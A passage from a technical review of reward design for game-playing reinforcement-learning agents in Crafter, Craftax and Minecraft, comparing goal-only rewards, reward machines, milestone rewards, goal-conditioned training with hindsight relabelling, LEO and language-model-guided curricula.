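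Success also depended on how much of the network the skills shared. Once the agent had reached the orcs, it succeeded about 60% of the time when the skills shared one or two layers, and about 50% when they shared none or all. But these skills were all part of the route to the mines, so neither experiment tests whether practice on unneeded fights helps.

A direct test would be to train PPO on the full game twice, once with the standard reward and once with no points for killing zombies or skeletons. If the team is right, the second agent should enter the dungeon less often. If it doesn't, fighting skill might still be useful, because monsters attack anyway and the health term gives the agent a reason to defend itself. Recording how each agent died on the surface would help show whether any difference came from better fighting or a quicker route to the ladder.

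The reverse test would add a zombie-fighting skill to SCALAR. In the main version, most of what the agent learned would stay in that skill's own three layers and might not help with anything else. SCALAR-TRXL would suit the test better because its skills share the whole transformer and have only small separate parts.

A designer who already knows which fights matter can train an agent on them directly. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a practice level that starts the player in the dungeon, next to a table and a furnace, and removes the kill requirement for opening the ladder. Two gnomes are on the floor below. According to notes in the code, the level skips the trip across the surface and introduces combat that the agent neglects in a longer task. An agent on this level practises against the enemies it will meet in the mines, so it depends less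 on anything it may have learned from zombies.

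## Paying only for the goal or for the steps towards it

The most direct way to stop rewarding an agent for making swords is to reward it only for collecting a diamond. Designers rarely do this because an untrained agent may never collect one.

### A reward the agent never receives

Suppose a goal takes four steps in a row, and an agent acting at random has a 5% chance (an invented number) of completing each step once it has completed the one before. It then reaches the goal in 0.05⁴ of its episodes, or one in 160,000. If only the goal is rewarded, all the other episodes earn zero, whether the agent completed three steps or none.

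Rewarding the steps as well as the goal lets the agent search for four fairly common events in turn instead of one very rare one. If the first step earns a reward, the agent receives a reward in one of every 20 episodes. Once it completes that step 90% of the time, it will reach the second by accident in 4.5% of episodes, and so on up to the goal.

Discounting favours nearby rewards, so it makes the problem worse when the goal is far away. Park and colleagues, using figures from earlier work, list the median number of frames needed to get several items in Minecraft: 280 for a log, 6,540 for iron ore and 23,975 for a diamond. Even with a fairly high discount factor of γ = 0.997, a log 280 frames away is worth 0.43 of a point at the start of the episode, while the diamond is worth less than 10⁻³¹.

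A goal-only reward can work when the goal is close. Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) needed recordings of an agent collecting wood in Crafter for *CLAW*. They used Moon and colleagues' training method but removed the reward for every achievement except collecting wood, keeping the small health term. The agent earned a point for only its first piece of wood in one version and for every piece in another. Wood is easy to find by accident. In their tests over 200 random worlds, an agent acting at random collected some in about a quarter of its episodes.

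This is one of the few cases in which researchers reduced Crafter's reward to a single achievement, but we can learn little from it about swords. Ayalew and colleagues used these agents to make demonstration videos, and the success rates they report are for programs that imitated the videos. They don't compare the behaviour of the wood-only agents with that of an agent trained on all 22 achievements.

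### A machine that rewards the next step

For a distant goal, the designer can reward the steps in order. *ARM-FM* does this with a reward machine, a small automaton that runs alongside the game. It has a handful of numbered states, each standing for a stage of the task, and rules for moving between them. In every frame, short functions check whether particular events have happened. If the current state has a rule for one of them, the machine moves to a new state and may add a reward:

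total reward = reward from the game + reward from the machine

The same event can therefore earn a reward at one stage of the task but not at another, which isn't possible with a fixed list of points.

In the diamond task, the game itself gives a reward only for the diamond. The machine adds four more:

| State | Event that moves the machine on | Added reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | Get wood | 0.25 | u1 |
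| u1 | Get stone | 0.50 | u2 |
| u2 | Get iron | 0.75 | u3 |
| u3 | Get diamond | 1.25 | u4 (finished) |

The machine starts in state u0. Finding water or killing a monster doesn't change the state or add any points. The first wood adds 0.25 points and moves the machine to u1, where only stone counts. A player that reaches the diamond has collected 2.75 points from the machine. The machine tracks only the four materials, so swords and pickaxes don't appear in it.

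The table gives the most likely intended version of the rewards, because the appendix of *ARM-FM* assigns all four to the move from u0 to u1. The machine makes that move only when the player gets wood, so under the rules as printed, the player would never receive the other three rewards.

GPT-4o wrote the machine from a description of the task, and a second language model criticised the drafts. The team did not correct the machine by hand for this game, which they attribute to the model's existing knowledge of games like Minecraft.

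The team then trained PPO in Craftium for 10 million frames, with three random seeds and γ = 0.99. With the machine, PPO consistently learned the whole sequence from wood to diamond, whereas PPO with the goal-only reward made negligible progress. The team reports learning curves but no numerical success rates, so the size of the gap is hard to compare with results from other games.

The two agents also differed in what they observed. The agent with the machine received a numerical encoding of a sentence describing the current step, so it had information about what to do next as well as a reward for doing it. *ARM-FM* tests these two kinds of help separately in a set of grid puzzles, where one agent had to learn up to ten tasks at once. The agent did best with both. When it had only the descriptions, its performance fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. With only the rewards, it could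 learn several tasks but struggled because it had no information about which step was active.

An agent with only the diamond task needs the descriptions less than one with ten tasks, so the rewards probably account for most of the improvement in Craftium. However, the team didn't run the diamond task with the rewards alone.

In another of its experiments, set in a maze with two keys and two locked doors, the agent first learned to collect the machine's rewards for keys and doors. Its success rate at the final goal rose sharply only after it had mastered that sequence. The team also tried a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for situations it can't yet predict and so needs no knowledge of the route. The agent with the bonus made no progress on this maze or on two others of similar difficulty.

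*ARM-FM* claims that its machines don't change which policy is best if no loop of states gives a net reward and the final reward is larger than everything an agent can earn without finishing. The diamond machine has no loops. But its first three rewards add up to 1.5, so the 1.25 for the diamond is too small unless the game's own diamond reward raises the total above 1.5.

When luck plays a part, a final reward that would otherwise be large enough doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring policy finds the most diamonds. Suppose the game adds one point for the diamond, so that a complete run earns 3.75. A bold policy finds a diamond in 50% of episodes and otherwise dies with only wood and stone, worth 0.75. A cautious one finds a diamond in 45% and otherwise ends with iron, worth 1.5. The cautious policy finds fewer diamonds but averages 2.51 points, compared with 2.25 for the bold one.

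### Twelve milestones in Minecraft

The best-known diamond result also came from rewarding the steps towards the goal. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presented DreamerV3, a successor to the DreamerV2 agent that failed to find diamonds in Crafter's first tests. An earlier version appeared in 2023 as *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Like its predecessor, DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and practises inside it. To the team's knowledge, it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a designed sequence of practice tasks.

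The agent did have a designed list of rewards. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), which copied DreamerV3's Minecraft set-up for its own experiments, lists twelve milestones worth one point each:

- log, plank, stick and crafting table
- wooden pickaxe, cobblestone and stone pickaxe
- iron ore, furnace, iron ingot and iron pickaxe
- diamond

This scheme rewards the diamond and each step towards it equally, and gives nothing for swords, food or fights. The list of rewarded items matches the count by Park and colleagues, who give 11 prerequisite items for a diamond in Minecraft. The rewards are still sparse, since an episode can last 36,000 frames and offers at most twelve points, but they start with an item as simple as a log.

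Restricting the list doesn't make the total any easier to interpret. In the replication, DreamerV3 averaged a return of 9.1 after 100 million frames. An agent that always made an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond would earn 11, so DreamerV3 could have averaged 9.1 without finding any diamonds. It could also have found them in as many as 76% of episodes, if it earned nothing in the rest.

Other evidence suggests that diamonds were hard to find. Hafner estimates that DreamerV3 needs about nine days of continuous play to find at least one, while an expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes (Scientific American, 2025). The comparison favours the human because the nine days include learning the game from scratch.

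The replication also trained older algorithms on the same milestones. IMPALA averaged 7.4 and Rainbow 6.3, so the choice of algorithm changed the score by up to about three milestones. A system that added hints from GPT-4 reached 10.0. None of these agents earned points for swords or trained with a reward for the diamond alone, so we can't tell from these results how much it helped to reward only steps on the route. But a short list of equal rewards, all on the route, can be enough for an agent to find its first diamonds.

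A newer agent, Dreamer 4, has also collected diamonds, which takes it more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it entirely on recorded play, without letting it act in the real game during training. Its network is given the task to pursue, and it learns to imitate the recordings before it practises in the learned model. Dreamer 4 is a more advanced diamond agent than DreamerV3, but it starts from examples of how to play, so its success doesn't show how well milestone points work for an agent that has to discover the route itself.

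### Changing one term of the reward

Comparisons that alter only part of the reward can show more directly how an agent responds to it. Park and colleagues trained PPO agents with memory on Craftax-Classic for 10 billion frames. They gave one agent the usual point for each of the 22 achievements and the health term, and subtracted ten points if it died. A second agent had the same training procedure and settings, but earned an additional reward for gaining items:

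added reward = 0.1 × number of items gained in this frame

Twelve kinds of item counted, including all the pickaxes and swords. The team subtracted 0.1 for each item the agent used up by placing something, so that it couldn't gain reward by placing a stone and mining it again. They subtracted nothing for materials used in crafting, so the agent could collect a piece of wood for 0.1 and turn it into another wood sword for a further 0.1. Making ten surplus tools earned as much as a new achievement.

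The team recorded both agents, together with one trained on the standard reward without a death penalty, and trained a separate network to imitate each set of recordings. The amount of data and the imitation method were closely matched. The last column counts how often the imitator made a tool after making its first of that kind:

| Reward of the recorded agent | Crafter score | Average episode | Repeat tools per episode |
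|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.7% | 324 frames | 0.2 |
| With death penalty | 97.8% | 7,191 frames | 7.6 |
| With death penalty and item reward | 94.2% | 5,398 frames | 39.5 |
| Half-and-half mix of the last two | 97.7% | 6,320 frames | 20.0 |

The item reward raised the number of repeat tools about fivefold, or sevenfold per frame, since these episodes were shorter. A second stone pickaxe can't mine anything that the first can't, so nearly all this work served only to earn reward. The game allows at most nine of each item, which leaves room for 48 repeats across the six tools. If every counted repeat added a tool, the imitator came close to this limit.

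This is clear evidence that a small reward for unneeded work can lead agents to do a great deal of it. The measurements come from imitators, but their training differed only in the recordings, so the extra tools almost certainly reflect what the recorded agents did.

To test whether the extra work hurt performance on a particular goal, Park and colleagues turned the imitators into agents that follow short instructions, and had a hand-written planner choose each step. The agent that started from the imitator without the item reward made an iron pickaxe within 300 frames in 28% of 100 attempts, compared with 11% for the agent that started from the imitator with it. Diamond rates within 500 frames were 3% and 0% respectively, too low to tell apart with so few attempts.

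But the agent that started from the mixed recordings did better than both, making iron pickaxes in 44% of attempts and getting diamonds in 7%. Some exposure to surplus crafting seems to have helped, perhaps because the agent saw more examples of gathering materials and making tools, but too much seems to have hurt. Each figure comes from a single trained imitator, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

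The first two rows of the table may matter more for diamonds. Without a death penalty, the imitator's episodes lasted 324 frames on average. The recorded agents took a median of 712 frames to collect a diamond, so most of the imitator's episodes would have ended too soon. With the penalty, its episodes lasted more than 20 times as long.

The table doesn't list the diamond rate, but the score of 97.8% also means it must be at least about 61%. That rate would produce the score if the other 21 achievements all had success rates of 100%, and any failures on those would require a higher diamond rate. The 20,000 recorded episodes from the two agents with a death penalty have almost exactly the same score, so luck in a small test doesn't explain the result.

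These agents earned a point for every kind of sword and still found diamonds in at least 61% of episodes. After the same 10 billion frames, Naderi and colleagues' agent, which had neither memory nor a death penalty, found them in 35%. This supports their finding that having no death penalty can keep the diamond rate low, and it suggests that the sword points are a smaller obstacle when training is long. SCALAR did even better with a tenth of the frames, so equal credit may still slow training a lot.

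All three of Park and colleagues' agents kept the full set of achievement rewards. Comparing them shows the effect of adding a reward for unneeded work and of penalising death, but not the effect of removing the sword points. As with SCALAR, measuring that would require a second training run that changes only the weights of the unneeded achievements.

### When the list of steps is wrong

Rewarding only the steps towards the goal requires a person or program to know what those steps are. If their list of steps is wrong, the agent learns the wrong things, and the cases in *ARM-FM* that needed human help show several ways this can happen.

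In one maze, GPT-4o's machine had no rule for a player that picked up a key and then dropped it, so it would have stayed in the state for opening the door while the key lay on the floor. A person suggested a rule for losing the key, and the agent then solved the task. In another maze, the machine had too few intermediate rewards, so a person proposed counting doors crossed or new rooms entered. For a set of robot tasks, the machine rewarded the right events in the wrong amounts. The robot learned to grasp an object but failed to carry it to the target until a person adjusted the rewards.

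The robot's machine, as printed, still contains a loophole. The robot earns 0.2 for coming near the object and 0.4 for grasping it, then loses 0.4 for letting go, which returns the machine to its first state. Each round therefore gives a net gain of 0.2, and eight rounds would earn 1.6 points, more than the 1.5 for completing the task. This contradicts the team's statement that none of its machines has a loop with a positive total, although they don't report that the robot ever exploited the loop. Subtracting 0.6 for letting go would bring each round's total to zero.

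The order of the steps can also cause problems. In Crafter, a player can mine coal before or after making a stone pickaxe, but a machine with a single chain of states has to put one of them first. Suppose it puts the pickaxe first, and the player mines coal before making one. If the machine checks whether the player has coal in its inventory, the player receives the reward as soon as the machine reaches that state. If it checks whether the player has just mined coal, the early piece doesn't count and the player has to mine another. A designer can avoid this by adding branches for both orders, or by giving a point for each prerequisite the first time it occurs, as in DreamerV3's milestones.

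Language models can quickly supply a plausible list, but it may describe the wrong game. Park and colleagues compared their hand-written planner with one that used a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, keeping the agent that carried out the steps the same. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 44% of attempts with the hand-written plan and 22% with the language model's plans. It collected a diamond in 7% of attempts with either planner. The model sometimes planned as if it were playing Minecraft and misused Crafter's tables and furnaces, which stay where the player puts them. GPT-5 made a similar mistake when it first estimated the materials for SCALAR's diamond. Park and colleagues used the plans as instructions, not as rewards, but a designer who based a reward on them would be training the agent on the plans' mistakes.

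## Telling the agent which goal counts

The rewards described so far don't depend on what the trainer wants in a particular episode. Another approach is to train one agent on many goals and name one of them at the start of each episode. The network, called a goal-conditioned policy, receives that goal as an extra input, and the agent earns a reward only for achieving that goal. The agent may learn to make swords, but a sword earns nothing when the trainer has asked for a diamond.

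### What naming the goal does to the best policy

Let p(g) be the share of episodes in which the trainer asks for goal g, let π_g be the agent's behaviour when asked for it, and let J_g be the average discounted return for that goal. Training then maximizes

J = Σ p(g) J_g(π_g)

The agent can behave one way when asked for a sword and another way when asked for a diamond, so it can maximize each term separately. Its best behaviour when asked for a diamond is the same as under a goal-only reward. In the earlier two-route example, route A is better when the trainer asks for a diamond, because the swords on route B add no reward. This holds whether the trainer asks for diamonds in half of the episodes or one in a hundred.

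The argument assumes a network large enough to hold all these behaviours. In practice, the goals still compete for training frames and network capacity, so dividing effort among them can hurt a goal-conditioned agent even though its optimal policy is right. The agent also faces the main weakness of a goal-only reward, since an agent asked for a diamond earns nothing until it finds one.

### Directed and undirected Crafter

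*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) calls Crafter's usual reward "undirected" because the agent gets equal credit for using any skill whenever it has the chance. Its directed version gives the agent an instruction of one to five goals and a point only for completing the next step. If the instruction is to collect a sapling and then make a wood sword, making the sword first earns nothing.

The goals are short phrases such as "make stone pickaxe". They include the 22 achievements and travel to points on a grid across the map. With only the achievements as goals, an agent might ignore the instruction and do everything it can in every episode, which would often satisfy the request by accident. The travel goals prevent this, because visiting every point on the grid as well would take far too long.

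One test instruction told the agent to travel to one corner of the map, place a stone, travel to the opposite corner and place another. Grigsby and colleagues saw the agent waste no time on unrelated tasks, even when it failed. They don't report how often agents did tasks they weren't asked to do, such as making a sword on the way to collecting coal, which would be the most direct measure of surplus work.

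### Turning a failure into a lesson about something else

Most early attempts to follow a long instruction fail. Grigsby and colleagues make these attempts more useful for training by changing the instruction afterwards, a technique known as hindsight relabelling.

Suppose the instruction is to collect wood, place a table and collect a diamond. The player collects wood, places the table, drinks from a lake and makes a wood pickaxe before a zombie kills it. It has earned two points out of three, and the agent has learned nothing about how to get a diamond. The training program then replaces the diamond with another goal that the player reached in the recording, such as the pickaxe. It recalculates the rewards as if the instruction had been to collect wood, place a table and make a wood pickaxe, so the same recording now counts as a complete success.

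The program leaves some failures as they are. In a simpler delivery game, Grigsby and colleagues also tried turning every attempt into a success. The agent then only had to predict when it would reach a goal, not whether it would, which gave it little to learn from.

Another of their tests checked whether an agent could learn from an achievement it was never rewarded for pursuing. The researchers never included "wake up" in the instructions, but the agent sometimes slept and woke anyway, and relabelling turned those occasions into examples. When the researchers later asked it to wake up, it did so in 99.9% of episodes. An agent trained without relabelling woke up in 4.5%, by chance.

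A sword can be treated the same way. If the player makes one while searching for diamonds, the recording can teach the agent what to do when asked for a sword. The relabelled point applies only to that request, so it doesn't make swords more valuable during a diamond search. Under equal credit, by contrast, the points for the sword and the diamond are added to the same return.

### Long instructions as a way to explore

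The table compares the directed agent with an equal-credit agent, trained on Crafter's standard reward, and with two weaker versions of the directed agent. The equal-credit agent used the same core algorithm, memory and number of frames as the directed agent (about 32 million frames, according to the training settings).

| | Equal credit | Directed | Directed, one goal at a time | Directed, no relabelling |
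|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make wood sword | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Collect stone | 97.5% | 99.5% | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| Place furnace | 93.6% | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Make stone sword | 92.3% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 86.3% | 97.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Collect coal | 69.5% | 90.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Defeat skeleton | 53.5% | 76.5% | 10.4% | 0.0% |

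Without relabelling, the directed agent never learned to make even a wood pickaxe. Relabelling single goals was enough for collecting stone, but not for the furnace or the stone tools.

Grigsby and colleagues attribute the difference to how far an instruction takes the player. A random instruction might ask for a table, a wood pickaxe and some stone, all of which the agent can already get. By the end, the player is near a table with stone in its inventory, so a random action could well produce a stone pickaxe. Relabelling adds this success to the training data, and the stone pickaxe can then serve as a step in later instructions. When the researchers revealed the instruction one step at a time instead of showing it all in advance, the agent never learned to collect stone.

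They point out that equal credit encourages the same kind of exploration. An agent rewarded for each first unlock does best by quickly repeating everything it has mastered and then looking for something new. So a trainer who stops rewarding every achievement loses a useful guide to exploration and needs to replace it.

The directed agent's higher rates don't prove that it learned more. In its tests, it had a whole episode for each goal, while the equal-credit agent had to fit all its achievements into one life. An agent asked only for coal can go straight to the caves, which could account for much of the 21-point gap for coal.

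With both kinds of training, all the agents had success rates near 0% for making an iron sword and collecting a diamond. The directed agent never collected iron when asked to. Favouring instructions that followed Crafter's natural order of skills didn't help.

Grigsby and colleagues had slightly more success when they also added goals such as being near iron or diamond. The agent still collected no iron when asked for iron alone, but when told to make a stone pickaxe and then collect iron, it found iron nearly 40% of the time. It could apparently carry out both steps but needed someone to tell it the first one.

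### One frame, 136 lessons

Relabelling usually swaps in only a few goals, because processing the same frame again for every goal is slow. In 2026, Matthews and colleagues presented a way to learn about all the goals at once, called LEO (Learn Everything all at Once).

The test built from Craftax-Classic has 136 goals, and the one built from the full game has 512. The goals include holding an exact number of an item, owning a tool, standing next to a particular block or creature, and, in the full game, reaching a dungeon floor. Some goals exclude each other, such as holding exactly four pieces of wood and holding exactly five.

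LEO learns Q-values. A Q-value Q(s, a, g) estimates how much discounted reward the agent will earn for goal g if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. An ordinary goal-conditioned agent receives g as an input and reduces this error for one goal at a time:

L(g) = [R(s′, g) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g)]²

Here s′ is the next state and R(s′, g) is the reward for reaching it. The first two terms give a new estimate based on what just happened, and the last is the old estimate. LEO's network receives only the state and produces the Q-values for every goal together. Its loss has the same form, but R and Q are now lists with one entry per goal:

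L = [**R**(s′) + γ max_a′ **Q**(s′, a′) − **Q**(s, a)]²

The commanded goal doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the trainer has asked for coal, and while looking for it the player mines a stone, going from four to five. For the goal of holding five stones, the reward is 1. If the network's old estimate was 0.6, the update raises it. For the goal of holding six stones, the reward is 0, but the player is now one stone closer, so the new estimate is probably higher too. The same frame also updates the estimates for coal, swords and everything else. None of these updates rewards the agent for mining stone when it has been told to find coal.

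In Craftax-Classic, which has 17 actions and 136 goals, the network produces 2,312 numbers per frame. With 512 goals, LEO ran 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, but relabelling every frame with every goal was 264 times slower than LEO.

### Why easy goals can suffer

LEO did well on many hard goals but often did worse than simpler methods on easy ones, probably because one network has to serve every goal. When the trainer asks for wood, the network also computes values for approaching skeletons, mining iron and growing plants, but the agent uses only the values for wood. A network that receives the goal at the start can use all its layers for that goal.

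Matthews and colleagues' solution, Dual LEO, trains a second network that does receive the goal. Both networks learn from the same frames. In the version built on PQN, the agent chooses actions using a weighted average:

Q = 0.3 × Q_all goals + 0.7 × Q_commanded goal

Suppose the player is next to coal. The all-goals network gives mining it a value of 0.10 and walking away 0.06, based on coal the player once mined by accident. The second network has not yet been trained on a successful request for coal, so its values are both close to 0. Mining therefore has the higher average. After enough successes, the second network's values become much larger and mostly determine the action.

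Coal collection in the full game followed this pattern during training. The all-goals network learned to collect coal early but ended up poor at it. The second network learned later and became much better, although a PQN agent with only this kind of network never learned to collect coal.

In the version built on PPO, an extra loss pushes the policy towards the action that LEO's network rates highest. This version had the highest mean success rate in both games after a billion frames. Its lead was small in Craftax-Classic, where plain goal-conditioned PPO did fairly well, and large in the full game, where plain PPO did poorly.

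### A 75% average with no iron

Matthews and colleagues plot the mean success rates without printing them, but they list the PQN version's result for each goal. Averaged over the 136 goals of Craftax-Classic, it comes to about 75%. These are some of the rates after a billion frames:

| Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Own a wood pickaxe | 100% |
| Own a stone pickaxe | 91% |
| Own a stone sword | 92% |
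| Stand next to iron (each of four directions) | 95–96% |
| Hold one piece of iron | 0% |
| Own an iron pickaxe | 0% |
| Own an iron sword | 0% |
| Stand next to a diamond (each of four directions) | 34–36% |
| Hold one diamond | 0% |

The average looks high partly because 76 of the 136 goals involve standing next to something, with each direction counted separately. Standing next to grass therefore counts four times, while owning an iron pickaxe counts once. Like a total over achievements, a mean over goals can hide failure on the one goal a trainer cares about.

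The agent could make a stone pickaxe or find iron when asked, but it had not learned to do both in the same life and then mine the iron. After the same number of frames, Naderi and colleagues' equal-credit agent made an iron pickaxe in about three-quarters of its episodes, and SCALAR collected a diamond in 88.2% of its episodes.

The algorithms and networks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the result shows that rewarding only the requested goal doesn't by itself get an agent to a diamond. Rewarding every achievement equally may help agents find iron, because an agent that already has a stone pickaxe can get its next reward by finding some. An agent asked only to own a stone pickaxe gets no further reward for using it.

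The zeros apply only to the PQN version, and the PPO version had the higher average. In the full game, the PQN version also made no iron pickaxes, and it reached the dungeon in 20% of attempts.

### Sharing the frames equally

Matthews and colleagues draw goals with equal probability from those the agent has reached at least once. No goal is worth more than another within an episode, but the goals have to share the training time. Split evenly, a billion frames would give each goal about 7.4 million if there were 136 goals, or about 2 million if there were 512.

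The division is less even in practice, because the agent gets a new goal as soon as it reaches the current one. Suppose 135 easy goals take 20 frames each, while a failed search for a diamond lasts 1,000 frames. The search would take up 27% of the frames, though it is one goal in 136. But an ordinary goal-conditioned agent would learn little from those frames, because it never reaches its goal in them. LEO can use them to learn about other goals.

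To measure how the number of goals affects learning, Matthews and colleagues trained agents on random subsets of the full game's goals, always for a billion frames. PPO's mean success rate fell steadily as the number of goals grew. LEO's levelled off once there were more than about 150 goals.

This is unusually direct evidence of divided effort. Adding a sword goal to the set doesn't reward the agent for making a sword when its goal is coal, so the best policy for each existing goal stays the same. PPO's decline must therefore come from learning, either because each goal gets fewer training frames or because the goals compete for network capacity.

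But the trend reversed for some goals, including owning a stone pickaxe. The researchers kept this goal in every subset, and agents did better at it when they had more other goals to practise. They suggest that the extra goals helped because an agent asked for wood or a table ended up closer to a stone pickaxe. For goals of medium difficulty, this help could outweigh the loss of practice time.

Sampling from all the goals, including ones the agent had never reached, made little difference in Craftax-Classic but made every method significantly worse in the full game. The drop was smaller for LEO and Dual LEO because they can still learn something from an episode spent on an impossible goal.

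### Letting a language model choose what to practise

If some goals are useful practice and others waste time, a trainer could try to tell them apart in advance. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, from October 2026, tests whether a language model can do this. The researchers wrote 256 goals for the full version of Craftax and trained a goal-conditioned PPO agent with memory. The agent earned one point only for reaching the requested goal, which also ended the episode.

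A common way to choose goals is by learning progress, which is how quickly the agent's success rate on a goal has been changing. This works poorly for a single distant target. The success rate on the target stays at zero, so there is no progress to measure, and the trainer doesn't value progress on other goals for its own sake.

Before training, the researchers asked Gemini 3.7 Flash which goals would help the agent learn which others. They asked about every pair five times and used the share of yes answers as the strength C of the link. A goal m then has a potential for the target t of

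D(m) = the largest value of 0.3^k × C₁ × … × C_k

over all chains of one or two links from m to t, where k is the number of links. If Gemini always agreed that practice at holding 32 wood helps with holding 64, the 32-wood goal has a potential of 0.3. A goal that helps only by way of the 32-wood goal has at most 0.09. The program gives a goal more practice when it has both high potential and recent progress:

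score(m) = √|progress(m)| × (importance(m) + potential(m))

It first rescales importance and potential to make them comparable. In these tests, only the target has any importance of its own.

The potential covers more than prerequisites. The researchers told Gemini to judge what the agent would retain from its practice. They also told it that a goal could help even if the game's rules didn't require it. In principle, Gemini could link fighting zombies to surviving in the dungeon, a kind of benefit that SCALAR's plans left out. The researchers didn't test how much such links contributed.

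Gemini also named up to three goals that the agent should be good at before direct practice on a harder goal was likely to help. The program allocated 80% of its adjustable practice according to the score, 10% to goals whose named prerequisites the agent already seemed good at, and 10% to goals drawn at random. Every method except training on the target alone also gave the target at least 4 of every 64 practice slots.

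### Between one goal and all of them

The researchers tested four targets, with five training runs for each. After about 1.5 billion frames, the mean success rates were:

| Target | Target only | Learning progress | With Gemini's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

For the fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the agent reached about 67% with Gemini's judgements. With learning progress alone, it reached a similar level but took longer, and when trained only on the target, it again ended at 0%.

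Practising only the target failed because the agent almost never reached it by accident. Spreading practice evenly over all 256 goals also failed for the wood and the furnace. The reserved slots alone gave each target about 94 million frames, so the cause probably wasn't too little direct practice. The successful agents spent much of their time on related goals first. In the best run for 64 wood, the program favoured smaller amounts of wood while the target's success rate was still zero, then moved to the target as the agent mastered them.

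As a check, the researchers shuffled the goal names in Gemini's network of links, so that links could join unrelated goals. The shuffled network still gave some of the benefit. But in the successful runs, useful steps such as approaching the ladder for the dungeon and getting a wood pickaxe for the furnace had still happened to receive high potential.

When all 256 goals mattered equally, Gemini's judgements helped early in training but made little difference by the end, when the mean success rate was about 13%. They helped more when the agent could use the behaviour it had learned for another goal as a skill, for 32 frames at a time. The mean success rate then reached 31.3%, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone, and the share of goals with any success rose from 31.6% to 41.3%.

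The single-target gains are large but uncertain. The dungeon rate of 44% has a standard deviation of 27 points across the five runs, and it fell to 16% when the program considered only direct links. The researchers also chose the targets after trial runs and kept only those that at least one method had learned. They dropped two candidates, including getting a stone sword or better. None of the four targets was a diamond.

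The method can detect when practice on one goal helps another, but not when it hurts it, because the potential is never negative. It also works only with the fixed list of goals that the researchers wrote.

Choosing goals well did not make up for the lack of other rewards either. The comparison agents in the SCALAR experiments earned points for achievements throughout each episode, and they reached the dungeon far more often after only a billion frames.
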